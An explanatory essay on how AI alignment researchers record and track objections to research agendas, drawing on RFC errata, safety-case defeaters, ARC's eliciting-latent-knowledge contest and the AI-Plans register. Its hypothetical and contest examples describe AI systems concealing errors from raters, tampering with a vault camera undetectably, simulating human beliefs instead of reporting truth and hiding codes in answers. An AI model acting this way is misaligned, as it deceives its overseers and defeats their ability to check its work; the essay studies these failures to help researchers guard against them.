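# How AI alignment researchers record and follow up objections to their research agendas

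## What counts as an objection, and what a record of one must contain

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, defines the problem more strictly, as keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems acceptably compatible with human values even in the worst case, under attack and in conditions unlike those of training. *Our priority research areas*, a funding call from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists two challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when the systems attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them.

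A research agenda is a programme of work based on the claim that a certain approach would help make AI systems safe. It may span dozens of papers from several organisations or consist of one person's series of essays. Researchers publish agendas on the websites of AI laboratories, on the preprint server arXiv, through government institutes such as AISI, and on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Much of this work never passes through a journal, so no editor can ask an author for a reply or attach a correction. Critics publish their objections in comments, rival papers or posts of their own.

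An objection is a stated reason why an agenda, or one claim in it, would fail or lacks support, though people use the word loosely.

### Five things that people call objections

In a hypothetical agenda called Approval Training, researchers ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers that earn high ratings. They argue that (A) raters prefer true answers to false ones, and (B) training makes the model produce what raters prefer, so (C) the trained model will answer truthfully, even on questions the raters cannot check.

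A **counterexample** describes a specific case in which the proposal gives the wrong result. Suppose a user asks the model to repair a program. The model fails to find the fault and suppresses the error message instead. The raters run the program, see no error, and rate this answer above an admission of failure, so training reinforces the concealment.

In *Proofs and Refutations*, a philosophical dialogue about a theorem on polyhedra, Imre Lakatos distinguished global counterexamples, which refute the conjecture itself, from local ones, which refute a step in its proof. The suppressed error message is both, since it refutes A and C together. But suppose the argument for A had been that raters read every answer to the end, and a critic showed that they skim. Skimming raters might still pick out the true answers, so the researchers would need a new argument for A but could keep their method.

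An **open problem** is a question that someone must answer before the proposal works. For example, "How should a rater judge an answer that would take an expert a week to check?" identifies an unfinished part of Approval Training rather than a failure, and its authors may well have listed the question themselves. Authors seem fairly good at listing such problems. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine substantively discussed limitations or remaining risk, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. One person did all the coding, so the figures are only indicative.

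An **erratum** is a published correction of a mistake in a finished work. Suppose the Approval Training paper states that raters agreed with one another on 91% of answers, and the true figure is 71%. The correction is an erratum, and it is also an objection if the 91% was the main evidence for A. Internet engineers have met a similar difficulty with errata to their technical standards, called RFCs. *Current Process for Handling RFC Errata Reports* (Russo and Mahoney, 2025) explains that an erratum should report an error in the document, not in the design it describes, but concedes that this distinction "may be too imprecise to avoid hard choices". A search for corrections needs several terms because publishers use them differently. Cambridge University Press' *Corrections, retractions and removals for journals* reserves "corrigendum" for an author's mistake and "erratum" for the publisher's,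 but UKRIO's *FAQ Correcting the Scholarly Record* (2023) notes that other publishers use one term for both.

A **defeater** is a recorded doubt about one step or one piece of evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a safety case claiming that a drone can fly safely in current wind conditions, to which the defeater adds "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". Suppose a company wants to release the approval-trained model as a homework helper for children, and cites high ratings from adults. A reviewer may doubt that adults' ratings are good evidence of how the model handles children's questions. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on how to write safety cases, calls this an undercutting defeater, because the evidence is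 too weak for the claim. A log of false answers that children received would be a rebutting defeater, because it contradicts the claim. Both defeaters concern this release, and either could be correct without refuting the research agenda.

The last case is a **disagreement about priorities**. A critic says that Approval Training will mostly make models more saleable, and that the researchers behind it should study something else. No sentence of the proposal would be false if the critic were right, which is a quick test for this kind of disagreement. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, describe a similar conflict, in which researchers worried about misinformation want models that invent fewer falsehoods, while researchers worried about an AI takeover may object to that work because it makes the models more competent.

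Such disputes are seldom resolved. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast, describes an earlier project in which opposing experts spent months in structured exchange and barely converged. Polls such as *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, which went first to a panel of 15 researchers, suit these disputes better than a list of items awaiting an answer. But some of the disputes involve beliefs about facts as well as matters of taste. Jha and colleagues point out that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so a researcher who dismisses the danger presumably finds it implausible, which is a factual belief. A dispute may therefore contain an objection, and whoever identifies it can record it as one.

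### The questions a record answers

A register is a maintained list that gives each objection's status and the proposal it targets. A useful entry must contain the answers to seven questions. The table gives these answers for the suppressed error message, alongside two existing formats: the Defeater Card, a template that Gohar and colleagues derived from 46 papers, and the form for reporting an erratum in an RFC.

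| Question | Entry for Approval Training | Defeater Card | RFC erratum report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which claim does it attack? | A, and through it C | Affected claim or evidence | Section and original text |
| In which version? | Second version of the paper | Version of the defeater, and phase of the system's life | RFC number |
| Who raised it? | Critic's name, date, link | Expertise of the people, or the tool | Reporter's name |
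| How serious is it? | Refutes the main claim | Severity and potential impact | Technical or editorial |
| Who must reply? | The authors | No separate field | Verifying party |
| What was the reply? | "We will use expert raters for code" | Mitigation, its limits, remaining risk | Notes |
| What is the status now? | Narrowed | Open, mitigated or residual | One of four statuses |

The fifth question is the hardest to answer for an alignment agenda. For RFCs, a designated body, not the author, has the final say on each technical report. Russo and Mahoney describe monthly emails that remind these bodies how many reports are still open, and mention that the addresses on file for older documents' authors are often out of date. People who posted an alignment agenda on a forum may also have moved on, and usually no one else is responsible for ruling on objections to it. A critic can ask for a reply,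 but no one is obliged to give one, so a register can only record whom the critic asked and when.

The reply is worth recording even when it defeats the objection. Gohar and colleagues argue that much of the insight from earlier reviews is lost when nobody keeps the exchange of challenge and response, and that rejected arguments can be as informative as accepted ones. The RFC system likewise keeps rejected errata reports on display, and RFC Editor's *Errata in RFCs* tells people to look through them before filing a new one.

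A longer form would capture more detail but collect fewer entries. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, whose forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Alignment papers record far less than even the shortest of these forms. Navaie audited eight of them for structured registers of assumptions, known unknowns and failure modes, and they scored near zero. Navaie proposes a code of practice that requires such a register even for exploratory work, and that gives full marks for handling corrections only to papers with a public issue tracker and an errata policy.

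One experiment offers weak evidence that a shared record helps, though the researchers in it were AI agents and the record held findings, not objections. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes five agents working to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When the experimenters removed the forum where the agents read one another's results, the agents' score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the available room for improvement. The experimenters ran each condition only once, so chance could explain some or all of the drop.

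### Statuses, and what "lost" means

Five statuses cover most cases.

- **Open**: nobody has given an adequate reply.
- **Answered**: a reply shows that the objection fails against the claim as the authors stated it.
- **Narrowed**: the claim survives under added assumptions.
- **Conceded**: the authors accept that the objection is right.
- **Moot**: the authors have given up the agenda, for whatever reason.

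"Narrowed" needs the most care, and the clearest example of it comes from mathematics. The conjecture in Lakatos's dialogue is that every polyhedron satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count its corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One response is to give up the conjecture, which corresponds to "conceded". Another, which corresponds to "narrowed", is to find and state the proof's unstated assumption, roughly that one can stretch the surface into a sphere. In the philosopher Gregory Currie's general form, "every P is Q" becomes "every P′ is Q", where P′ stands for the full set of premises that the proof needs.

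Approval Training can make the same move by replying that the model will answer truthfully on questions where the raters can check the answer. That may well be true, but the original claim covered the questions they cannot check, which were the reason to care about the agenda. An entry marked "narrowed" should therefore quote the new assumption. Lakatos also described a more dubious response, monster-barring, in which the defender redefines the terms so that the counterexample no longer counts ("a hollow cube is not really a polyhedron"). If Approval Training declares that a suppressed error message is "not really an answer", it will probably call the objection answered, but a careful record-keeper would mark the objection narrowed or leave it open.

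The other statuses can also mislead. Conceding an objection does not fix the problem it raised. The RFC system began with two states, verified and rejected, and in 2008 its managers added a third, "Held for Document Update", which now covers technical items that are clearly wrong but have no clear fix. Marking an objection "moot" does not record who was right, which the next person to revive the idea will want to know.

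An objection is lost when a reader of the proposal can no longer find it, or when nobody has recorded its status. This can happen whether or not the objection has been resolved. An open problem that has stood on an agenda's front page for six years is unresolved but not lost, because anyone can see it. An objection that has been resolved by a decisive reply is still lost if the reply sits in a comment thread, with no link to it from the proposal or the original criticism.

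Ordinary citation makes such losses likely. A critic cites the proposal, but the proposal came first, so its readers won't find the criticism there unless someone goes back and adds it. Cambridge University Press deals with this by linking correction notices and articles in both directions. Alignment research has had no general equivalent. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an early index of the field, complained that the field had "nearly no ratchet" and no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why".

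### Why a software bug is easier to log

Someone who reports a bug can usually say what to run, what happened and what should have happened. Reports about deployed AI products roughly fit this pattern. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Developers told them that a useful report includes the model's name and version, the channel through which the user accessed it, and the user's location. These facts exist, even though most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

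An agenda often has no running system on which to test objections, though this is less true than it was. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 fixes on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours, and brought that version's alignment scores close to those of the finished product. Researchers can now find out within days whether Approval Training makes a model flatter its raters. They can't yet directly test the objection that a model far more capable than its raters will deceive them, because no such model exists. Jha and colleagues note that researchers worried about takeover lack generally superhuman systems to align and so study stand-ins. A record that contains only "tested, no failure found" hides the remaining dispute over whether the stand-in resembles the real system.

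There is also no agreed specification. Jha and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "alignment" in the research literature: that a system reliably does the task its developers set, that it does not worsen harmful trends in society, and that it does not pursue undesirable ends of its own. A model trained on approval that keeps users pleased and returning every hour might satisfy its developers but alarm a critic who holds the second view, even though both could describe its behaviour correctly. Navaie observes that when the claim is that a catastrophic failure will never happen, nobody can ethically test the system until it fails, as an engineer might test a beam. No number of good results can close an objection to such a claim the way a passing test closes a bug report.

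The proposal can also change, because research agendas get rewritten. AISI says it will fill in the thinner parts of its own in "future versions". An RFC, by contrast, never changes after publication, which is why it needs errata and why an erratum report can quote a sentence and rely on it staying there. Suppose Approval Training is criticized and then quietly adds "on questions the raters can check" to its claim. A year later the objection appears to attack something the paper never said, and a newcomer concludes that the critic misread it. Mitigating one alignment failure can also worsen another, so an objection marked "answered" against the second version may apply again to the third.

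## Stating an objection so that it can be answered: the contest on eliciting latent knowledge

An objection is easier to track when both sides have agreed in advance what would count as one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research organisation, arranged this for the problem of how to train an AI system to report what it knows, even where people can't check the answer. ARC posed the problem in December 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In early 2022 it offered prizes for solutions and published a list of the ways earlier proposals had failed.

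### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines an AI that protects a diamond in a vault, using defences too complicated for the owner to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera would show if the AI carried them out. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose videos look good to them. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would still show a diamond on its pedestal, so the owner would approve.

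A predictor that correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show must in some sense contain the information that the camera was tampered with. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train the reporter is to ask only questions that people can answer with confidence, reward correct answers, and hope that it answers harder questions just as honestly.

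To test this hope, they suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows that show which depends on which. Given the values of some variables, one can calculate probabilities for the rest. The human's net might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there.

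Training could then produce either of two reporters. The **direct translator** finds the diamond in the predictor's nodes and converts its position into the human's terms. The **human simulator** uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. But if the people who label the training data never make a mistake, both reporters give the same answers throughout training, so training does not favour the direct translator. If the labellers do make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

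### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues found this flaw using a method they describe as a game. Each round has five steps, shown here with the strategy above.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy: train on questions that people can answer confidently.
2. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail: the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets.
3. The builder names the reporter that training ought to produce in that world: the direct translator.
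4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce: the human simulator.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's world is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker must think of another world. Otherwise the builder must think of another strategy, which has to work in this world too.

For the breaker to win, the model must understand the question, give an unambiguously wrong answer, and know better. The best evidence that it knows better is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place. Either player may be vague about details they could supply if asked. If nobody can make a counterexample precise, Christiano and colleagues take that as a sign that they have trusted their own intuitions too far.

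Their report goes through several more rounds. In one, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what really happened. Suppose this operator can think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software and exploits the ninth. An observer who doesn't think of that flaw will miss the tampering, and so will a reporter that imitates the observer. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more patient observer, who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human knows.

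So the builder gives people AI assistants that do science and explain the results. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the automatic adjustment by which models learn, may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than any process people can follow. This counts as a failure because Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a little to the computation needed for training. Finally, the builder lets people adopt the best Bayes net that gradient descent could find, and the breaker points out that this net might have no node for "diamond". Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch.

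### The nine features

For the contest, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* condensed the breaker's worlds into nine features. An entry had to work in a world with all nine, or show that some were impossible or contradicted one another.

1. Translation from the predictor's net to the human's can be arbitrarily complex.
2. The human's net is simpler than the predictor's, by an arbitrarily large margin.
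3. The predictor's net is arbitrarily large, and each human concept depends on a constant fraction of it, so translation takes arbitrarily much computation.
4. Reasoning within the human's net is cheap, at least to the standard that the questions require.
5. The predictor can sometimes work out what people will believe before it works out what is true.
6. The predictor's net has a short description despite its size, as a few physical laws can describe a vast simulation.
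7. Some actions lead to tampering that the predictor foresees but that looks innocent to people.
8. After the tampering, there may be no further action that would expose it.
9. Some undetectable tampering has nothing recognizably in common with the detectable kind.

A builder might propose rewarding speed by penalizing reporters for the computation they use, because the human simulator must reason through the whole human net to answer even one question, whereas the direct translator only has to look the answer up. The first two features don't affect this proposal, since they concern complexity and not speed.

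Feature 3 does affect it. If the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes, "looking up" the diamond may mean consulting many of them. The builder can reply that the predictor has already done most of this computation and the translator can reuse it. But by feature 4 the simulator needs little computation however large the predictor grows, so beyond some size the simulator is faster than the translator. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than their others, since someone might devise questions that force the simulator to do difficult reasoning. ARC's published version of feature 4 explicitly leaves that possibility open.

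The builder can also penalize the reporter for all the computation the predictor did before the reporter read its results. An honest reporter can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. The simulator has to wait until the end of the video, because the thief's fake screen might rip and reveal the theft.

Feature 5 defeats this version. Suppose the thief first rigs the camera perfectly, and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the theft is still uncertain, but what people will believe is already settled. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it has established either that the diamond will be there or that people will think so. This shortcut does no harm on ordinary training cases, so training may well produce it.

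*Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses ideas that people suggested after the report. Its objections match features 7 to 9. One idea was to recognize hidden tampering by its resemblance to visible tampering. ARC's counterexample is an AI that first installs a device to cut its own power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Any slight change to the plan then results in no tampering at all, so there is no visible tampering to compare with the hidden kind. ARC awarded retroactive prizes of $1,000 to $5,000 for four existing proposals and added the relevant counterexamples to its list.

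### A list that bound later entrants

An entry could win $5,000 without solving ELK if it forced the breaker to come up with something new. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal that it had not considered and that seemed sufficiently promising or took a new idea to break.

If several people submitted similar proposals to the contest, ARC could describe the idea in the comments, with credit and a counterexample. Later entries then had to handle that counterexample as well as the existing ones. This gave entrants a financial reason to read old objections before writing, while the RFC system can only advise people to look through earlier errata.

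The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports in *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that the first round drew 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, and that it awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000, but nobody won the $50,000 prize.

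The results post sorted about 90% of the entries into families and gave the counterexamples that broke each one. These are some of them.

| Strategy | What breaks it | Award for the best entries |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state as a random seed to choose among plausible stories | Honourable mention |
| Penalize a reporter that would help another model predict human beliefs | A human simulator scrambled so that nothing else can use it | Honourable mention |
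| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | The reporter hides a code in details that nobody can check | Prize |
| Require similar answers when the predictor's internal state is similar | The predictor may store sentences, where adding "not" changes everything | Prize |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | The predictor adopts a new way of predicting, and simulation is the easiest way to cover it | Prize |

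Whether an entry won a prize or an honourable mention depended on how much the breaker had to assume to defeat it. In the third row, a reporter could hide a code simply by varying its phrasing. ARC thought this was nearly always possible, so entries defeated this way earned only an honourable mention. Some entrants removed the phrasing and required the answers to be consistent. The breaker then had to assume that the reporter could hide its code in unconstrained facts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC judged this a substantial extra assumption about the world and awarded those entries prizes. It named 16 people or teams who had proposed some version of this strategy, and said that it had underestimated how much the submissions would converge.

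### Where the record was weak

These objections were easy to track because every proposal was a training strategy for the same imaginary vault, the rules made the builder responsible for replying, and eight of the nine features came with a link to a fuller explanation. ARC also had staff who read the entries and decided whether a counterexample applied, and few alignment agendas have anyone who does this.

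Even so, the decisions were not always clear. Some entries let the reporter choose which parts of the predictor to read and penalized it for reading too many. ARC defeated these with a counterexample that had the same structure as the one about the thief and the camera but wasn't technically identical, and it admitted that it was unclear whether such entries deserved a prize. It also acknowledged "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest, and said it had no time to correct mistakes. It did not publish all the submissions, so the results post gives no counterexample for roughly 20 proposals.

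In the LessWrong comments on the results post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an entrant known as P. argued that no known counterexample broke his fifth proposal. Christiano first replied as though it were one of the strategies that reward usefulness to a second AI. After a long exchange, he realized he had been looking at P.'s second submission, and he sketched a different counterexample for the fifth. He thought it would probably work, but said that it was not yet a formal description and that he would think about it more. P. posted a rebuttal and later withdrew his endorsement of it, and the exchange stops there. The objection is open by this report's definitions, though someone who read only the results post would assume that ARC had settled it.

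The list also did not cover objections to the problem itself. *Is ELK enough?*, a separate forum post, describes plausible predictors for which even a direct translator would report that the diamond is in the vault whether or not it is there. If so, someone could satisfy all nine features and still lose the diamond.

### Do worst-case counterexamples matter?

A more general complaint is that the breaker's worlds may never exist. ARC doesn't deny this. Its contest announcement says such situations "may or may not come up in practice", and its earlier post on counterexamples claims only that the failures are possible, without estimating how probable they are.

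Christiano and colleagues give several reasons for working this way. A method that copes with AI of roughly human ability might fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and no time to develop a replacement. Researchers can also test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. Christiano and colleagues agree that a real model's reasoning would be much messier than a Bayes net, but think it would be strange for a method to work on the messy case and fail on the simple one.

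That last argument is a good defence of the Bayes nets, but the nine features go much further, requiring several gaps that are all arbitrarily large. Christiano and colleagues say that one of their own examples, in which translation has to pass through more and more layers of physics, isn't particularly realistic and couldn't continue forever. A counterexample on ARC's list therefore shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but it doesn't show how likely the failure is, which someone deciding whether to try the strategy on an actual model would also want to know.

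A commenter on LessWrong made a sharper version of the complaint. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, had put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at perhaps one in three, and said that ARC was unlikely to relax the problem until it met a counterexample that looked like a fundamental obstacle. The commenter replied that refusing to relax the problem was a mistake that ruled out the most promising directions. Many different models can fit the same training data, the commenter argued, so a solution has to assume something about the model's structure, and no such assumption holds for every possible model. The contest rules let a builder exclude a world by showing that it was impossible, but not by showing that it was very unlikely, which is probably the most anyone could show about the structure of a real model.

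### What happened to the list

Nobody seems to have maintained the list after the contest. ARC edited the announcement to say that it was no longer accepting submissions, but the page still lists the same nine features, without the harder counterexamples from the results post. The next entry on ARC's blog after the results announces *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper on an open problem that had become central to ARC's approach to ELK. Anyone with a new proposal today has to collect the objections from the original report, three or four posts and the comments on those posts.

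The original objection has fared better. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned it into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider a training strategy that does not favour any robustly capable agent over another, where a robustly capable agent is one that acts optimally however circumstances change. If the evaluator who marks the answers makes no mistakes in training but would make one in some situation outside it, the strategy may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator.

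This theorem proves the objection to the simplest strategy but has little bearing on the nine features. The speed penalty, for example, is meant to make training favor one of two reporters that answer equally well. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the human and the AI divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside the ontology mismatch behind all of ARC's counterexamples. They write that the field has lacked a precise formal framework for ELK. They cite the 2021 report but not the contest, so a reader can trace the theorem back to the original problem without learning that 197 proposed solutions exist.

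## Checking whether an objection is already listed: problem lists and registers of criticism

ARC's list covered a single problem. Someone who objects to a different agenda can search researchers' lists of open problems for whole fields, or one of two registers that list criticisms by agenda.

### Lists from 2016 and 2024

The best-known list is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues. They surveyed 170 papers and picked five problems they considered ready for experiments: how to avoid harmful side effects, keep a system from gaming its reward, supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money, let it explore safely, and keep it reliable when conditions change. The suppressed error message from Approval Training belongs under the second problem, reward hacking, and the complaint that raters can't check hard answers belongs under the third, scalable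 oversight. A reader can work this out in minutes, but learns only that the general problem is well known, because the list doesn't include objections to particular proposals.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives each of its five problems a section and a name that later researchers kept using, but doesn't track whether each problem is open or solved. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) went through all five, with examples of failures and preventive measures. It comes closest to a progress report, and described keeping an AI from damaging its surroundings during ordinary tasks as already realistic. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) criticized the list by matching three of the problems to real cases to find what the original definitions had missed. It did not check which problems researchers had solved.

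*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), written by researchers from more than 20 institutions, identifies 18 challenges and breaks them down into over 200 research questions. A reader is more likely to find a specific doubt there than in a list of five problems. But the longer list is much more work to keep up to date, and nobody seems to have published a count of how many of its questions have answers.

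A newer list, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), separates problems on which there is no scientific consensus from those where AI safety practice conflicts with established risk management. Unlike the previous two lists, it also identifies who is best placed to work on the problems. This comes close to recording who must reply, though an organisation can be well placed to solve a problem without having agreed to try.

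### Objections with section numbers

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their answers internally. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field's open problems into three groups, covering its methods, applications and place in society. Nearly 30 researchers contributed, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, combined their views for the funder Schmidt Sciences.

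Many of the section headings are themselves objections. Section 2.2.3, for example, is headed "Probes detect correlations, rather than causal variables, in hidden activations". A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity, perhaps to detect when a model is lying. If someone proposes this method for catching dishonest models, a critic can cite section 2.2.3 and argue that the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanied lying in the training examples.

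Section 2.1.2a explains why a network doesn't split neatly into its visible parts, and also gives the evidence for this. Single neurons respond to several unrelated things, and so do attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Sharkey and colleagues cite the studies behind each point, so a reader can check how good the studies are.

This list is the most useful for someone with an objection to a method, but it records how things stood in January 2025. It has no field for a reply, and it's unclear who would fill one in. The paper states that its perspectives aren't necessarily those of any individual author. If someone built a probe that reliably found causes, no one in particular would be responsible for updating section 2.2.3.

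### A list for people seeking grants

UK AISI funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, whose problem list sets out what AISI would like to see solved. One part of the list, *Computational Complexity Theory*, covers nine problems. Most have a summary, a paragraph on why the problem matters, suggested reading and some numbered subproblems. Ten of the 34 subproblems concern debate between AI systems.

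Some of these say what would settle them. One asks for a proof of the computational no-coincidence conjecture, which formalizes the idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Another concerns backdoors, hidden triggers that make an AI system behave differently, and asks for a class of functions that is efficient to defend against them but not efficient to learn. Anyone who produced such a proof or such a class could show that the item was finished. By contrast, "Are there good protocols for training a prover?" could stay open forever, because nobody has said what would make a protocol good. (The prover here is a powerful but untrusted AI whose answers a weaker system has to check.)

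The numbering restarts under each heading, so "subproblem 4" could mean any of four questions. None of the 34 items is marked as solved or in progress. AISI probably knows more than anyone else about who is working on what, because it has to read the applications and follow the projects it funds. It could add a status to each item with little extra work.

### AI-Plans and its arithmetic

The first of the two registers is a website, AI-Plans. Its launch post explained that alignment plans were scattered and that outsiders had no easy way to find out what was wrong with them. Because judging a whole plan is hard and judging one criticism of it might be easier, users would vote only on the criticisms, and the site would calculate each plan's rank from those votes.

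In the first design, the plan with the fewest criticism points came top, which would have favoured plans that nobody had read. The site soon changed to a different rule, which AI-Plans describes in a funding application. Users submit two kinds of critique, strengths and vulnerabilities, and others vote on them. Votes from users with a better record count for more. The plan's score is then

score = (sum of the scores of its strengths) − (sum of the scores of its vulnerabilities).

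Suppose users give Approval Training two strengths, "cheap to run" with 6 points and "uses existing methods" with 5, and one vulnerability, the suppressed error message, with 9. Its score is 6 + 5 − 9 = 2. An unreviewed plan with the same flaw gets 0, and one for which users have entered only the flaw gets −9. These scores differ because of what users have entered, not because of how well the plans would work. Subtraction makes sense if strengths can compensate for weaknesses, but being cheap to run doesn't compensate for training a model to hide its errors.

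The site had a better idea about replies. An author who thought they could answer some of the criticisms would select them and post a new version of the plan that quoted them. The remaining criticisms would carry over automatically, so the author could not drop old objections by quietly rewording a claim. Selecting a criticism proves only that the author claims to have dealt with it, but most records don't contain even that.

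However, it works only if authors use the site. At the launch, the team was adding about five plans a day itself and looking for copywriters to speed this up, so many of the plans' authors may never have visited. A user called Ruby, who had considered a similar feature for LessWrong, predicted in a comment on the launch post that many authors would find the criticisms annoying and beside the point, and wouldn't want to appear in a ranking.

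Ruby also doubted that strangers could criticize plans usefully, because some plans made sense only to people who had spent hours talking to their authors. Even ARC's long report on ELK might not have fully conveyed its ideas. The site's founder, Kabir Kumar, replied that a serious plan ought to be clear to its readers, and that users could point out a lack of clarity as a vulnerability. That is a fair standard for authors, but Christiano's mix-up over P.'s proposals in the ELK contest supports Ruby's doubt.

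Ruby also had doubts about the categories. A critic often says, "You assume X, but it isn't clear that X is true." The right response is to investigate X, but a register designed for revised plans has no place to record the investigation. As of January 2024, AI-Plans still planned to add "sub critiques", apparently so that users could criticize a critique.

It is unclear how many plans and critiques the site ever held. One AI-Plans funding application, which seems to be the earlier one because it mentions only two critique events, lists over 180 plans. The application with figures for January 2024 lists "100+" plans and "150+" critiques. Both can be true, but it is odd for a growing site to switch to the smaller number. If the later figures are roughly right, plans had about one and a half critiques each on average, so one person's opinion could decide a plan's rank.

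A forum user who looked at the site some time later found only one plan with a score above zero. The site may have held many other plans that scored zero or less, either because users found more vulnerabilities than strengths in them or because few users voted. By then or soon after, the organisation was also working on other projects, such as a hackathon on evaluating AI models and the research programme it advertised in AI-Plans' *Directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks*.

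### When experts marked the critiques

AI-Plans also paid people to write critiques, at events it called Critique-a-Thons. After the first one, AI-Plans' *Looking for judges for critiques of alignment plans* reported that participants had submitted more than 40 critiques and refined them to 11. The organisers were still looking for volunteers to judge these.

The December 2023 event had two stages, according to AI-Plans' announcement. People first added strengths and vulnerabilities to the site, with $100 for whoever added the most. The only check on quality was that critiques with a negative score didn't count. Participants then formed pairs, in which one person argued that a critique was accurate and the other that it wasn't. The next day they swapped sides, then wrote up the debate. The best write-up earned $400. Swapping sides was good training for critics, since anyone who heard an argument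 they hadn't thought of could use it the next day.

AI-Plans' *Review of Alignment Plan Critiques* shows that the judges, who didn't know who had written the critiques, disagreed widely. One critique concerned weak-to-strong generalization, in which researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers to learn how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The critics argued that the benchmarks were inadequate, especially the one based on chess, and that some test material had probably leaked into the training data. For accuracy, Ramana Kumar of Google DeepMind gave it 9 out of 10, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French organisation EffiSciences gave it 7, and an anonymous judge gave it 4. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave it an overall rating of 2.

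The 9 and the 2 are not quite comparable, because one is a score for accuracy alone. Soares thought the critics were wrong about chess, but his main complaint was that they had ignored whether the method would help prevent AI from killing everyone. He made much the same complaint about other critiques in the event. This disagreement is largely about priorities, and averaging the scores would confuse it with a disagreement about facts.

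In a second critique of the same paper, a participant named Tetraspace warned that the strong model might learn to report what its supervisor would believe, and called this "Flatter-the-Supervisor". ARC had described the same problem two years earlier as the "human simulator", but the critique doesn't mention ARC.

The anonymous judge recognized the objection and replied that the strong model in the paper's experiments did not simply copy the weak model's errors, which the judge considered substantial evidence against the worry. The experiments are only indirect evidence about the more capable systems that concerned ARC. On the definitions used here, the objection should stay open with the reply attached. Instead, the reply is part of the explanation for the other critique's poor marks, and Tetraspace's own critique got 2 out of 10 for accuracy.

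### What an entry in the Shallow Review contains

The other register is a yearly index of the whole field. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the third edition of this index, which earlier contained the complaint about the lack of a ratchet. The 2025 edition sorts about 800 links under some 70 agendas, and the team spent about two hours on each entry.

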